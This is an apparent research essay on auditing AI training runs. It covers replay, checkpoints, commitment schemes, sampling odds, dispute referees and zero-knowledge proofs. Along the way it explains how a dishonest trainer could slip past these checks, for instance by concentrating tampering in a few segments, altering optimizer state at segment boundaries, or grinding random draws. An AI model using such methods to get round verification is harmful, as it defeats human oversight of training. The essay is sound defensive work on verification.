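An auditor who has the model generate its answers again may not get the same text. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should always select the most likely next token. The model produced 80 different texts, which first differed at the 103rd token. In training, one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, its score and the update that follows. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts matched, but such a match holds only if the GPU type and software version stay the same.

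Hatta puts the slowdown from those kernels at about 61.5%, roughly three times Cankaya's figure, and reports that the SGLang team reduced it to about 34%. The team also worked with the slime project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses the related problem of getting identical answers when a different number of chips shares each matrix product.

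It is safer for the trainer to record the answers than to count on regenerating them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a tool for investigating why AI agents fail, takes this approach. The tool runs ordinary code again but logs the model's output and every other input that could vary. For a training run, the record should contain:

- every prompt and answer, token by token
- every response from a tool, such as a search result or the output of a program
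- the score of each answer
- the version of the weights that wrote each answer
- which answers the chips processed together, and when

Text takes up little space. At four bytes a token, a billion tokens fill four gigabytes.

*ScaleRLT* (2026), a study of looped transformers, shows why the last item is necessary. These language models pass data through the same layers several times. In all 167 tests with real weights, replaying recorded answers gave the same bits when the batch schedule and the kernel were unchanged. Batches sometimes shrank as answers finished, so the replay had to follow those changes too. The bits never matched when the researchers switched between two sets of kernels, even though both had produced identical text, or when they replayed an answer alone that had originally shared a batch. The tests used only eight prompts, in the style of school mathematics problems.

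A training record can mislead the auditor even if it replays exactly. The auditor can load the weights that supposedly generated an answer and check that the answer was likely. But a trainer could generate a hundred answers to each prompt and record only those that push the model towards a hidden goal. Each recorded answer would still look plausible. To prevent this, the trainer could commit in advance to the random seed for every answer, and the auditor could regenerate a random sample of the answers. This works only if the auditor can reproduce the model's output exactly.

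Tool responses are harder to check. A web page may have changed since the run, and a search engine may return different results. Unless the tool's operator kept its own log or signed the responses, the auditor has to rely on the trainer's account of what the model received.

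## Which checkpoints must be kept, and how many must be checked?

An auditor who has the training data in its exact order also needs checkpoints to replay parts of the run. If the trainer kept only the final weights, the auditor would have to repeat the whole run and could compare results only once, at the end. If the results didn't match, the auditor couldn't tell whether the trainer had cheated at step 20 or at step 900, or whether rounding differences had built up. With checkpoints, the auditor of the small run can replay any of its ten segments alone, or replay all ten at once on ten machines.

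### What a checkpoint must contain

Resuming a model's training requires more saved data than running the model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of how to speed up reinforcement learning for a large language model, describes both kinds of file for the same model. The 16-bit weights used to run it take up about 225 GB. The resumable checkpoint takes up 923 GB because it holds 32-bit weights, all the optimizer state, the step-size schedule and the state of the data loader.

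The optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which presents a system for saving checkpoints, calls this state essential for restarting. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, warn that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

A trainer recovering from a crash may be able to tolerate a brief disturbance, but an auditor can't. In the earlier example, where the auditor starts the running average at zero, the missing value shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 44 steps. By then the auditor's weights already differ from the trainer's, and nothing in training corrects the difference.

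*Checkmate* (2025) reports a test with complete checkpoints. The researchers trained an image classifier for 500 steps, then repeated the run with the same seed but stopped at every second step and restored both the weights and the optimizer state. The two runs had the same training error throughout.

Under Adam, a checkpoint needs at least 12 bytes per weight, four for the weight itself and four for each of two running averages. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports such a checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion weights, which comes to 2 terabytes. It leaves out the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which the software rebuilds after loading. Many trainers save that copy too, for a total of 14 bytes per weight, the figure Sun and colleagues use. The formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) also gives 14 bytes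 for Adam, but 10 for Muon, which keeps only one running average.

Some ways of reducing checkpoint storage work for crash recovery but not for audits. Sun and colleagues save half of a model's layers at a time and build a full checkpoint from two consecutive halves. This halved storage, and the resumed runs ended with the same training error as the originals. But the combined checkpoint mixes layers from two points in training, so the original run was never in that state. An auditor who started from it would not reproduce the trainer's next checkpoint.

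### Commit first, then draw

A spot check is fair only if the trainer can't predict it and can't change the evidence afterwards. The order of events should therefore be:

1. The trainer finishes the run and publishes one Merkle root for all the checkpoints and a hash of the final model.
2. A random number that did not exist before selects the segments.
3. The trainer opens those segments by handing over their checkpoints, the data, and the hashes that link the files to the root.
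4. The auditor checks the hashes, replays each segment and compares the results.

*OVIG* selects the segments to check by hashing the trainer's commitments together with a public value that appears only after the trainer has committed, such as the output of a service that publishes random numbers. If the selection depended on the commitments alone, a trainer could change an irrelevant byte, see which segments came up, and repeat until the selection missed every false one. Against a check that catches 95% of cheats, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

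In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the auditor instead draws the segments using its own secret. This is simpler, but outsiders can't tell whether the auditor drew them fairly or favoured the trainer. To discourage lazy auditors from approving a run without replaying anything, the scheme also adds harmless deviations to the run and pays auditors for each one they find.

The trainer must also open its files by a deadline. Without one, it could claim to have lost whichever checkpoints would expose it. Srivastava and colleagues therefore count a trainer as having failed if it does not produce a requested value in time. An honest trainer needs good backups, since a broken disk would look the same as a refusal.

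The segments must also connect, or a trainer could commit to segments from an honest run and deliver a different model. Nguyen and colleagues admit that SciCheck, as they describe it, has this gap. *OVIG* closes it by using one committed checkpoint as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. The first checkpoint must match the agreed starting model, and the last must match the model the client receives.

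The optimizer state must also match where two segments meet. In the earlier example, one weight had a running average of 0.5 after step 500, and a gradient of 0.1 then brought that average to 0.46. Suppose a segment ends at step 500, and the trainer replaces the 0.5 with 5 in the checkpoint that starts the next segment. The new average is then 4.51, and the weight moves almost ten times as far. Both segments still replay perfectly, so an auditor who compares only the weights where they meet will miss the change.

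### The chance of catching a cheat

Call a segment false if honest training from its first checkpoint does not lead to its last. If a share s of all segments is false, a randomly drawn segment is honest with probability 1 − s. The cheat escapes only if all k drawn segments are honest, so the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

This assumes that a false segment always fails when the auditor replays it. For a 95% chance of detection, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s):

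| Share of segments that are false | Segments to replay |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the auditor needs to check about 3/s segments. The total number of segments hardly matters when it is large, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a bigger country.

*OVIG*'s cost example, which checks 25 of 500 segments, looks weak by this measure. If five segments (1%) were false, the audit would catch the trainer only about 23% of the time. The chance of detection would reach 95% only if about 11% of the segments were false. The scheme relies on the threat of losing a deposit to compensate for this low detection rate.

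The chance of detection depends on the share of segments that are false, rather than the share of steps, so a trainer trying to avoid detection would concentrate the tampering in a few segments. Suppose a run of one million steps is divided into 1,000 equal segments. Tampering with 10,000 steps spread evenly through the run would make every segment false, and checking any one of them would expose it. The same number of consecutive steps could fit into ten segments, or 1% of the total.

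A trainer who needs to falsify only one segment will nearly always escape detection if the auditor checks a small random sample. The chance of drawing that segment is the number of draws divided by the number of segments, or about 0.3% for 299 draws from 100,000. To catch it 95% of the time, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run. An attacker may need to tamper with only a small part of the run. In *OVIG*'s benchmark test, described earlier, interfering with 100 of 10,000 steps was enough to change each targeted answer.

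An auditor can improve the odds of catching a false segment by choosing some segments deliberately and the rest at random. The last segment is worth checking every time, and so are segments in which the weights moved unusually far, as Jia and colleagues proposed. Shavit suggests that auditors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the trainer has to commit before it knows what they will look for. These measures make even one false segment riskier for the trainer, but nobody can quantify the added risk.

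### Storage against replay

The number of draws is nearly fixed, so the auditor can replay less only if the segments are shorter, and shorter segments require more checkpoints. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from a real run. They assume a model with one trillion weights at 14 bytes each, so each checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes. They also assume that 1% of the segments are false, and that the auditor wants a 95% chance of catching at least one and never draws the same segment twice.

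| Segments in the run | Storage | Segments to replay | Share of the run replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.4 exabytes | 298 | 0.3% |

The first row needs fewer than 299 draws because each honest segment the auditor rules out raises the chance that the next draw is one of the ten false ones.

Shavit expects trainers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and replaying 258 segments, or 26% of the run, exceeds even the higher figure. Replaying so many segments also makes the audit more likely to reject an honest trainer. If a tolerance check wrongly fails one honest segment in 200, an honest trainer would fail at least one of the 258 about 73% of the time. When *OVIG* reused its boundaries under new conditions, an average of only 0.055% of honest segments failed, but at that rate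 an honest trainer would still fail this audit about 13% of the time. Without exact replay, the auditor can keep this risk to 5% only if the check fails no more than about one honest segment in 5,000.

At the other extreme, saving the checkpoints is as much of a problem as storing them. If the run lasted 90 days, the trainer would have to save 14 terabytes every 78 seconds, or about 180 gigabytes a second without a break. In *FlashNext-RL*, saving a 923 GB checkpoint held up training for 71 seconds. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which checkpointing took 12% of total training time, and up to 43% in some cases. (The storage saving in *OVIG* described earlier came from moving the other way, towards fewer checkpoints and longer segments.)

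A trainer whose runs repeat bit for bit can instead save hashes often and checkpoints rarely. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses this method for a different purpose, to choose an experiment's checkpoints without bias. The first run records a hash of the model every 100 steps but saves no checkpoints. The researchers then choose the steps they want, retrain from the seed, save the model at those steps, and stop if a hash does not match.

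In the trillion-weight example, the trainer could publish 100,000 hashes but keep only 1,000 checkpoints. After the draw, it would recreate the start of each selected segment by rerunning the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. That would take about 13% of the original computation. The auditor would still replay only 0.3% of the run, and storage would stay at 14 petabytes. The hashes would have to cover the optimizer state too, and computing them takes time, as the Open-1B run showed. I know of no large run that has tried this arrangement, so its overhead in practice is uncertain.

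### SciCheck: a small test of the whole procedure

SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, also saves space by deleting checkpoints early. The trainer first posts a full description of the run. At the end of each epoch, it publishes a Merkle root for that epoch's checkpoints. A random draw then selects segments, and the trainer deletes everything else. Peak storage was 5 to 17 times lower than if every checkpoint had been kept.

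The auditor then judges the run in two ways. The first is a statistical judge. The auditor trains a reference model on part of the data and records 15 or 16 statistics at every step, such as the size of the gradient and the change in the error. A detector trained on these records looks for anomalies in the trainer's own statistics. A separate test measures how consistently the gradient's entries point in one direction:

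η = (mean)² / ((mean)² + variance)

If a cheat flips the sign of a share s of the entries, η falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Flipping 10% of the entries leaves η at 64% of that value, and flipping 30% leaves it at 16%. The auditor rejects a run whose η is below 40% of the reference model's, so this test misses most cases of 10% flipping but catches every case of 30% flipping.

The second is a spot check, in which the auditor replays ten segments of 50 steps each. The auditor measures the distance between the weights at the end of the replay and the weights the trainer saved at that step, then divides it by the distance the weights moved during the replay. If the result is above a calibrated tolerance, the auditor rejects the run.

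Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of small model, with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights: a classifier for particle-physics data, an image classifier for cats and dogs, and an autoencoder that reconstructs pictures of handwritten digits. The dishonest trainers flipped gradient signs, corrupted training examples, or fabricated the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the run. To fabricate the ending, they stopped training, copied the statistics from their last genuine epoch, added a little noise, and submitted the same checkpoint repeatedly.

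The F1 score in the table combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the auditor rejected. A perfect score is 1, and an auditor who rejected every run would score 0.40.

| Model | F1 score | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted with 10% fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics classifier | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
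| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

The auditor caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted examples. It accepted 2–4% of runs with 30% fabricated and none with 50% fabricated.

The spot check alone matched the result of combining it with the statistical detectors for two of the models, and did slightly better for the image classifier. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the statistical detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. They also accounted for most of the verification time, which was 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because they required training a reference model. The spot check took less than 1.5 seconds.

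The results roughly fit the formula. With 10% of a run fabricated and ten draws, a cheating trainer should escape detection at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. For the image classifier, 22 of 45 such runs passed the spot check. In 21 of them, mostly through bad luck, no draw landed on a fabricated segment. The formula assumes that the auditor catches any fabricated segment it draws, but in the remaining run one passed. The trainer had honestly computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps before training stopped, so the error was 0.58, below that auditor's tolerance of 0.65.

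Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if segments are drawn after every epoch, the trainer knows once all ten draws have appeared that nobody will check the rest of the run. In a run of 25 epochs, this happens before the last epoch about two times in three. They suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. They did not include this rule or the public ledger for the commitments in their experiments.

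SciCheck is good evidence that replay catches forgeries that statistics miss, but only at a very small scale. Its largest model is about two million times smaller than the one in the storage example. The forgery was also crude, because a checkpoint that never changes is easy to expose by replay. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the more elaborate forgeries that have fooled Proof-of-Learning. A trainer who tampered with a single segment would have had a 1.5–12% chance of being caught.

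### Who can be trusted with the checkpoints?

Opening a segment gives the auditor a working copy of the model, and sampling does little to limit this exposure. In the example with 1,000 segments, 258 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten false segments. They have the same chance of including at least one of the run's last ten segments, whose checkpoints are almost the finished model.

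A thief could run the trillion-weight model with only part of one of these checkpoints, the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 terabytes. With the optimizer state as well, the thief could continue the training where the trainer left off. Shavit points out that anyone who has the weights can copy them without being noticed.

Adding auditors makes the audit harder to corrupt, but it also increases the risk that someone steals the model. In *OVIG*, every committee member receives the opened checkpoints, so a committee of five adds five places where the checkpoints could leak. Each auditor would need security as good as the trainer's and enough computing power to replay the segments. As with matching hardware, the organizations most likely to have both may be the trainer's competitors.

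Trainers are likely to refuse, so Shavit proposes replaying the segments on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Without one, a replay audit can go ahead only if the trainer accepts the auditor. The trainer then has a say in who checks its work, and an auditor who hopes to be accepted again has a reason not to find fault.

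## Can an auditor with far less computing power check a very large run?

An auditor with 1,000 chips could spot-check one of the largest known training runs in about 40 days, but would need about 36 years to repeat all of it. The 40-day estimate holds only if the trainer saved a great many checkpoints and the auditor's chips can run the model. Another procedure lets someone with very little computing power decide which of two parties trained a model correctly, but it works only if one of them has honestly repeated the whole run.

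### Computing, memory and arrangement

A small auditor may lack enough computing power, enough memory or the trainer's arrangement of chips. An auditor short of computing power can take longer to perform the operations the audit requires.

Memory is a stricter limit, because the auditor must be able to hold the whole model to replay even one training step. The trillion-weight model in the storage example takes up 14 terabytes with its optimizer state. That would fill 175 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, before leaving any room for gradients and intermediate results. An auditor with fewer chips could keep the model on disk and load a few layers at a time, but at 10 gigabytes a second, reading 14 terabytes and writing them back would take about 47 minutes for every step.

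The arrangement of chips affects the order in which they add numbers, which can change the exact result. Suppose the trainer used 100,000 chips in 100 groups of 1,000, with one copy of the model in each group. An auditor with 1,000 chips of the same type can form one such group, work through the 100 shares of each batch in turn, and add the gradients in the trainer's order. Each step takes 100 times as long, but the result can match the trainer's bit for bit. An auditor with 300 chips can't form a full group, and would have to imitate the way the trainer's 1,000 chips divided individual sums. With a method such as CertiSum, that division doesn't affect the result, but only if the trainer used the method from the start.

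Spot checks reduce the total computing an auditor needs because the auditor replays fewer steps, but each replayed step still needs the same memory and the same order of sums.

Shavit expects clusters that can replay large runs to be hard to maintain, and suggests that auditors might question the trainer instead. For example, they could ask for extra checkpoints between two existing ones, each with a lower error than the one before. The trainer would recompute these in its own data centre, and a small neutral cluster would check the answers. Shavit offers this only as a direction for research. A falling error would be weak evidence by itself, because averaging two real checkpoints in different proportions might also produce a series in which the error falls.

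### What a spot check costs

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimated in June 2025 that xAI had used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train its language model Grok-3. The estimate draws on the length of the training, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. If each of the auditor's chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and repeating the run would take about 13.3 million chip-days.

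The table applies this to the spot checks in the trillion-weight example, which have a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1% of the segments. The price of $2 per chip-hour is also an assumption.

| Segments in the run | Share replayed | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 40 days | $1.9 million |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 13 months | $19 million |
| 1,000 | 26% | 9.4 years | $165 million |
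| Any number, full replay | 100% | 36 years | $640 million |

Only the first row looks practical for an auditor of this size, and it requires the trainer to save 100,000 checkpoints or be able to recreate them. If the auditor could reproduce the trainer's results bit for bit only by using software as slow as Open-1B's, the 40 days would become 200 to 280.

More recently, Epoch AI named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which raises every figure in the table by about 9%. Larger runs may exist, because some developers publish too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI often estimates the compute for those models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, the 40-day audit could take anywhere from 18 to 88 days, so an auditor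 should get the true figure from the trainer before agreeing to a deadline.

The growth of training runs is a bigger problem for a small auditor. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year at that rate, the same spot check on the same 1,000 chips would take about 200 days. The auditor would still need to replay about 300 segments, so the check would take 40 days again only if the trainer divided the run into five times as many segments.

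Smaller runs are much easier to check. The auditor could replay an entire run of 10²⁵ operations in less than ten months. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that size in 2025.

### How a weak referee settles a dispute

Spot checks leave most of the run unexamined. In a dispute procedure, an auditor repeats the whole run, and a referee decides who is right if the results differ. Arun and colleagues trace the idea to 2013 work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs. If the trainer and auditor start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first step where their results differ. At least one of them got that step wrong, so the referee needs to repeat only that step.

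Srivastava and colleagues use Merkle trees to find where two training runs diverge. A client who suspects the trainer asks an auditor to repeat the training and hash the weights at the same steps as the trainer. Each party builds a tree from its hashes. If the two roots match, the trainer passes. If they don't, the parties compare the trees from the root down to locate the divergence.

Suppose that in the small run of 1,000 steps, the trainer used a false batch at step 537. There are eleven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 1,000, so the tree has four levels below the root. The parties compare one hash at each level:

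1. The hash covering steps 0 to 700 differs, so the first disagreement is in that half of the tree.
2. The hash covering steps 0 to 300 matches, which leaves steps 400 to 700.
3. The hash covering steps 400 and 500 matches, which leaves steps 600 and 700.
4. The hash for step 600 differs.

The parties therefore agree about step 500 and disagree about step 600. The referee can take the step 500 checkpoint from either of them, confirm its hash, replay 100 steps and see whose step 600 checkpoint matches the result. Even with 100,000 checkpoints, the search would take only 17 comparisons.

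The published version hashes only the weights, so the two parties' hashes might match at step 500 even if they give the referee different optimizer states. Hashing the whole checkpoint would fix this.

The referee's job is also still too big when the run trains a frontier model. If the run were split into 100,000 segments, 1,000 chips could replay one in only about three hours, but the referee would need a cluster that can hold the model and reproduce the trainer's arithmetic.

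### Verde: narrowing the dispute to one operation

Arun and colleagues' procedure, Verde, avoids this by continuing the search inside the training step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix product.

The parties begin by finding the step. Each keeps N checkpoints during training and sends the referee their hashes, all at once because there are so few. The referee finds the first pair that differs. Both parties then rerun the segment that ends there, saving N checkpoints within it, and repeat this until they reach a single step. In the small run, which has ten segments, they would rerun steps 501 to 600 and save a checkpoint after every ten. They would then rerun steps 531 to 540 and save one after each. This takes 110 steps, or 11% of the run. In general, the share of the run that each party has to repeat is at most

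1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

| Checkpoints kept | Work repeated in a dispute | Storage, 8 billion weights | Storage, 1 trillion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Under 6% | A few hundred gigabytes | 280 terabytes |
| 100 | Under 1.1% | A few terabytes | 1.4 petabytes |

The figures for eight billion weights come from Arun and colleagues and leave out the optimizer state, which would triple them under Adam. The figures for a trillion weights include it. Even 1.4 petabytes is a tenth of the smallest amount in the spot-check example. For a run the size of Grok-3's on 100,000 chips, a dispute would take each party about a week with 20 checkpoints, or a little over a day with 100.

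The parties could avoid the reruns by hashing the model after every step, but this is slow. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an eight-billion-weight model took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Once the referee knows the step, both parties run it again and make a record of every operation in it. Each record names the operation, the operations before and after it, and the hashes of all its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first record that differs. What happens next depends on the difference:

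- If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks at the model the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. An input from the starting checkpoint must match the hash both parties accepted, and an input from an earlier operation must match that operation's output, on which they also agreed.
- If they disagree about an output, the referee recomputes the operation.

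The referee needs to redo some of the model's arithmetic only when the dispute is over an output. The false batch at step 537 would be a disputed input, and the referee could resolve it by comparing the batch with the agreed data. Neither party can switch to different records at this stage, because the checkpoint hashes they sent earlier are the roots of Merkle trees built from these records.

Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. They say the largest operation in most language models, a matrix product in the attention layers, can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The referee therefore doesn't need a cluster, but it must match an honest party's result bit for bit. This requires a library such as RepOps, the same type of chip, or an emulator such as Hawkeye, which is fast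 enough for a single operation.

Verde has not had a realistic test. Arun and colleagues implemented the procedure, but their published measurements mostly concern the speed of RepOps. In a run on thousands of chips, the records would also have to cover every sum the chips compute together, since a dishonest trainer could falsify one of those.

### The need for one honest full-size party

The referee in these schemes can manage with little computing power only because another party repeats all the training, which at least doubles the total computing cost. Repeating a run the size of Grok-3's would cost about $640 million at the price assumed above.

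In return, the client needs only one honest party, however many others cheat. If several parties give different answers, the referee can settle the disputes two parties at a time, and the honest party wins each of its disputes. A committee that votes, like *OVIG*'s, needs an honest majority.

The procedure fails if every party cheats. If they all report the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they report different false results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last. Parties can also fail together without conspiring. Arun and colleagues warn that one fault could affect all the trainers that use the same outside data centre. An auditor might also copy the trainer's hashes instead of repeating the training, so the trainer should keep its hashes secret until the auditor has committed to its own.

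The procedure also fails if honest runs don't match bit for bit. The parties would then disagree at the first rounding difference, probably within the first few steps, and the referee would rule against whichever party's chip rounds differently from the referee's own. If the trainer cheated later in the run, the search would stop before reaching that point.

Both papers assume that one auditor repeats the whole run, but a dispute could start from any checkpoint the trainer has committed to, so several auditors could share the work. Ten auditors with 10,000 chips each could replay a run the size of Grok-3's in about 133 days. Each segment would need its own honest auditor, because a trainer who bribed one of the ten could hide its misconduct in that auditor's share. An auditor with only enough computing power for spot checks could use the referee to prove that a mismatch was the trainer's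 fault, but would miss misconduct in the segments it skipped.

### Who could repeat a frontier run?

Few organizations have enough chips to repeat a very large run. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The largest data centre it knows of, which serves Anthropic and Amazon, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could repeat a run the size of Grok-3's in 19 days.

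Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. So enough chips exist outside the trainer's company to check a very large run, but whoever controls them is likely to have a stake in the result.

A rival laboratory has the chips and expertise to audit a very large run. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a client asking two competing services to audit each other. If the results match bit for bit, the referee protects the trainer from a rival's false accusations. But a rival who repeats the whole run needs the trainer's data, code and settings, and ends up with a copy of the finished model. Two laboratories that regularly audit each other might also agree to overlook problems, and each would have to give up weeks of its own training time.

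Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some of the largest developers mainly rent their computing, so a cloud provider may already have the right chips in the right arrangement to repeat the run. But the provider would risk losing a very large customer if it reported misconduct, and some providers, such as Google, also develop competing models. Repeating the run in the same data centre would also repeat any fault in the equipment there.

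A state institute doesn't depend on the trainer for income, but there is little public evidence that any such institute could repeat a frontier run. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute will help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund. At $2 per chip-hour, the entire fund would pay for about one full replay of a run the size of Grok-3's, while the cheapest spot check in the table would cost less than 0.3% of the fund. Helping direct the fund also gives the institute a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to want the fund's investments to succeed. If governments are checking each other's training runs, as Shavit envisages, neither is likely to accept the other's institute as neutral.

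The remaining option is to use the trainer's own cluster under supervision. It has enough memory and the right arrangement, and the data and weights never have to leave the building. On 100,000 chips, replaying 0.3% of the run would take less than ten hours, and replaying 26% about five weeks. However, the trainer controls the machines and could make them return the stored checkpoint without computing anything. OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators (thezvi, *AI #197*), but an evaluator in the building can't see what a chip is computing.

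The auditor could make this kind of fraud harder by borrowing the last stage of Verde. The trainer would replay the chosen steps and commit to a record of every operation, and the auditor would recompute a random selection of those operations on its own machine. Even a small selection would probably expose a trainer that had invented most of the replay, but the auditor would probably miss a few falsified operations among millions.

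## Can proofs or trusted hardware replace sharing everything with an auditor?

Proofs and trusted hardware can replace some of what a trainer would otherwise have to share. So far they have worked only for small models or for fine-tuning, and some rely on assumptions that a determined trainer could break. With all of them, the trainer keeps its secrets and the training run produces evidence that an auditor can check, but the auditor has to trust something else, such as a chip maker or a program running on the trainer's own computer.

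### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof demands the least trust. To build one, the trainer writes the whole computation as a very long list of equations. For one weight and a simple update rule, an equation might be

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

In simplified form, the trainer commits to all the numbers and combines the equations into two polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds. The auditor compares the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so if there are 2²⁵⁵ points to choose from, a false computation has practically no chance of passing. The trainer also mixes in random numbers to hide everything else.

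To check a cryptographic proof of training, the auditor doesn't need the training data, intermediate weights or GPUs. It does have to trust the cryptography and the software that turned training into equations, because a mistake in that software could leave part of the computation unchecked. A proof covers only the run it describes, so it cannot rule out a second, undeclared run.

The main drawback is the amount of computation that proofs require. The equations use whole numbers from a fixed range, while GPUs use floating point. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU would normally perform.

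Researchers have made these proofs much faster, but the published results are hard to compare. Kaizen (2024) improved the way proofs of many training steps combine, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes as essential for getting beyond toy examples. According to Liu and Sharma, another system, zkDL, can prove an update of a network with 10 million weights in less than a second. For larger models, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites VeriLoRA, which needs about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step of fine-tuning a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one GPU would need about 29 days to prove 10,000 steps.

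VeriLoRA can handle such a large model because it proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which takes relatively little compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096. Together, these have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original number.

### The 2025 proposal for verifiable fine-tuning

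*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system built around LoRA. The trainer first publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model, and a manifest that lists the settings and the rules for using the data. The trainer then proves each training step, and the software combines these proofs into one.

With inputs of 2,048 tokens, proving a step on a server with two to four GPUs took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and checking it on a laptop took 181 milliseconds. The approximations raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2–3%.

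The proof can also cover rules about the data. In one simulated case, at most 5% of each epoch's examples could be medical, and the auditor confirmed that the trainer met this limit without seeing any examples. But the proof only counts labels, so a trainer who labelled medical records as general text could exceed the limit and still pass.

Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its size, so their 16.8 seconds can't be compared with VeriLoRA's 250 seconds. Their formula for the computation in a step includes the LoRA matrices and the attention checks but omits multiplication by the frozen weights, which is most of the computation in a large model.

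The system also accepts a small error in each number to allow for rounding and approximation. As with the earlier tolerances, a dishonest trainer might use this allowance at every step to push the model in a chosen direction. Akgül and colleagues tested cruder cheating, such as a sudden change in the step size, which made the proofs fail immediately.

### The 2026 proposal for frontier training

Training a large model from scratch is much harder to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing proof methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. They propose a design that they expect to add only about 2–10% to the trainer's costs. It works as follows:

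1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and an exact description of a training step.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the messages that servers send one another.
3. The auditor picks a step, one of its results, and some entries of that result at random.
4. The trainer reruns the step on its own GPUs to recover the numbers.
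5. The trainer proves that these numbers match the earlier hashes and that the chosen entries are correct. The auditor sees only the proof.

The auditor learns roughly how large the model is and how many layers it has, but does not see the data, the weights or the rest of the design.

Proving only a sample of the work saves most of the computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one training step has about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. At the speed they assume, proving them all would take 1,024 GPUs about 174 years. Checking 4,605 random entries of most matrix products, and fewer for attention, would take the same GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000.

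If 1% of a result's entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰, but if only 0.01% are wrong, the chance is 63%. The auditor also has to pick a step that was tampered with. In the example budget for a run of 100,000 steps, $326,000 pays for full proofs of ten steps and about 10,600 smaller checks. The design is therefore a private spot check, and a trainer who tampers with only a few steps can escape detection, much as they could with a replay.

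Checking random steps works better against large lies about how much computing a run used. Suppose a trainer uses twice as much data as it declared. About half of its steps will then contain undeclared inputs, and seven random checks will find at least one of them 99% of the time. Each proof can also include a running total of the operations performed so far and show that the total is below a declared limit. A regulator could use this to check that a run stayed under a computing threshold without learning anything else about the model.

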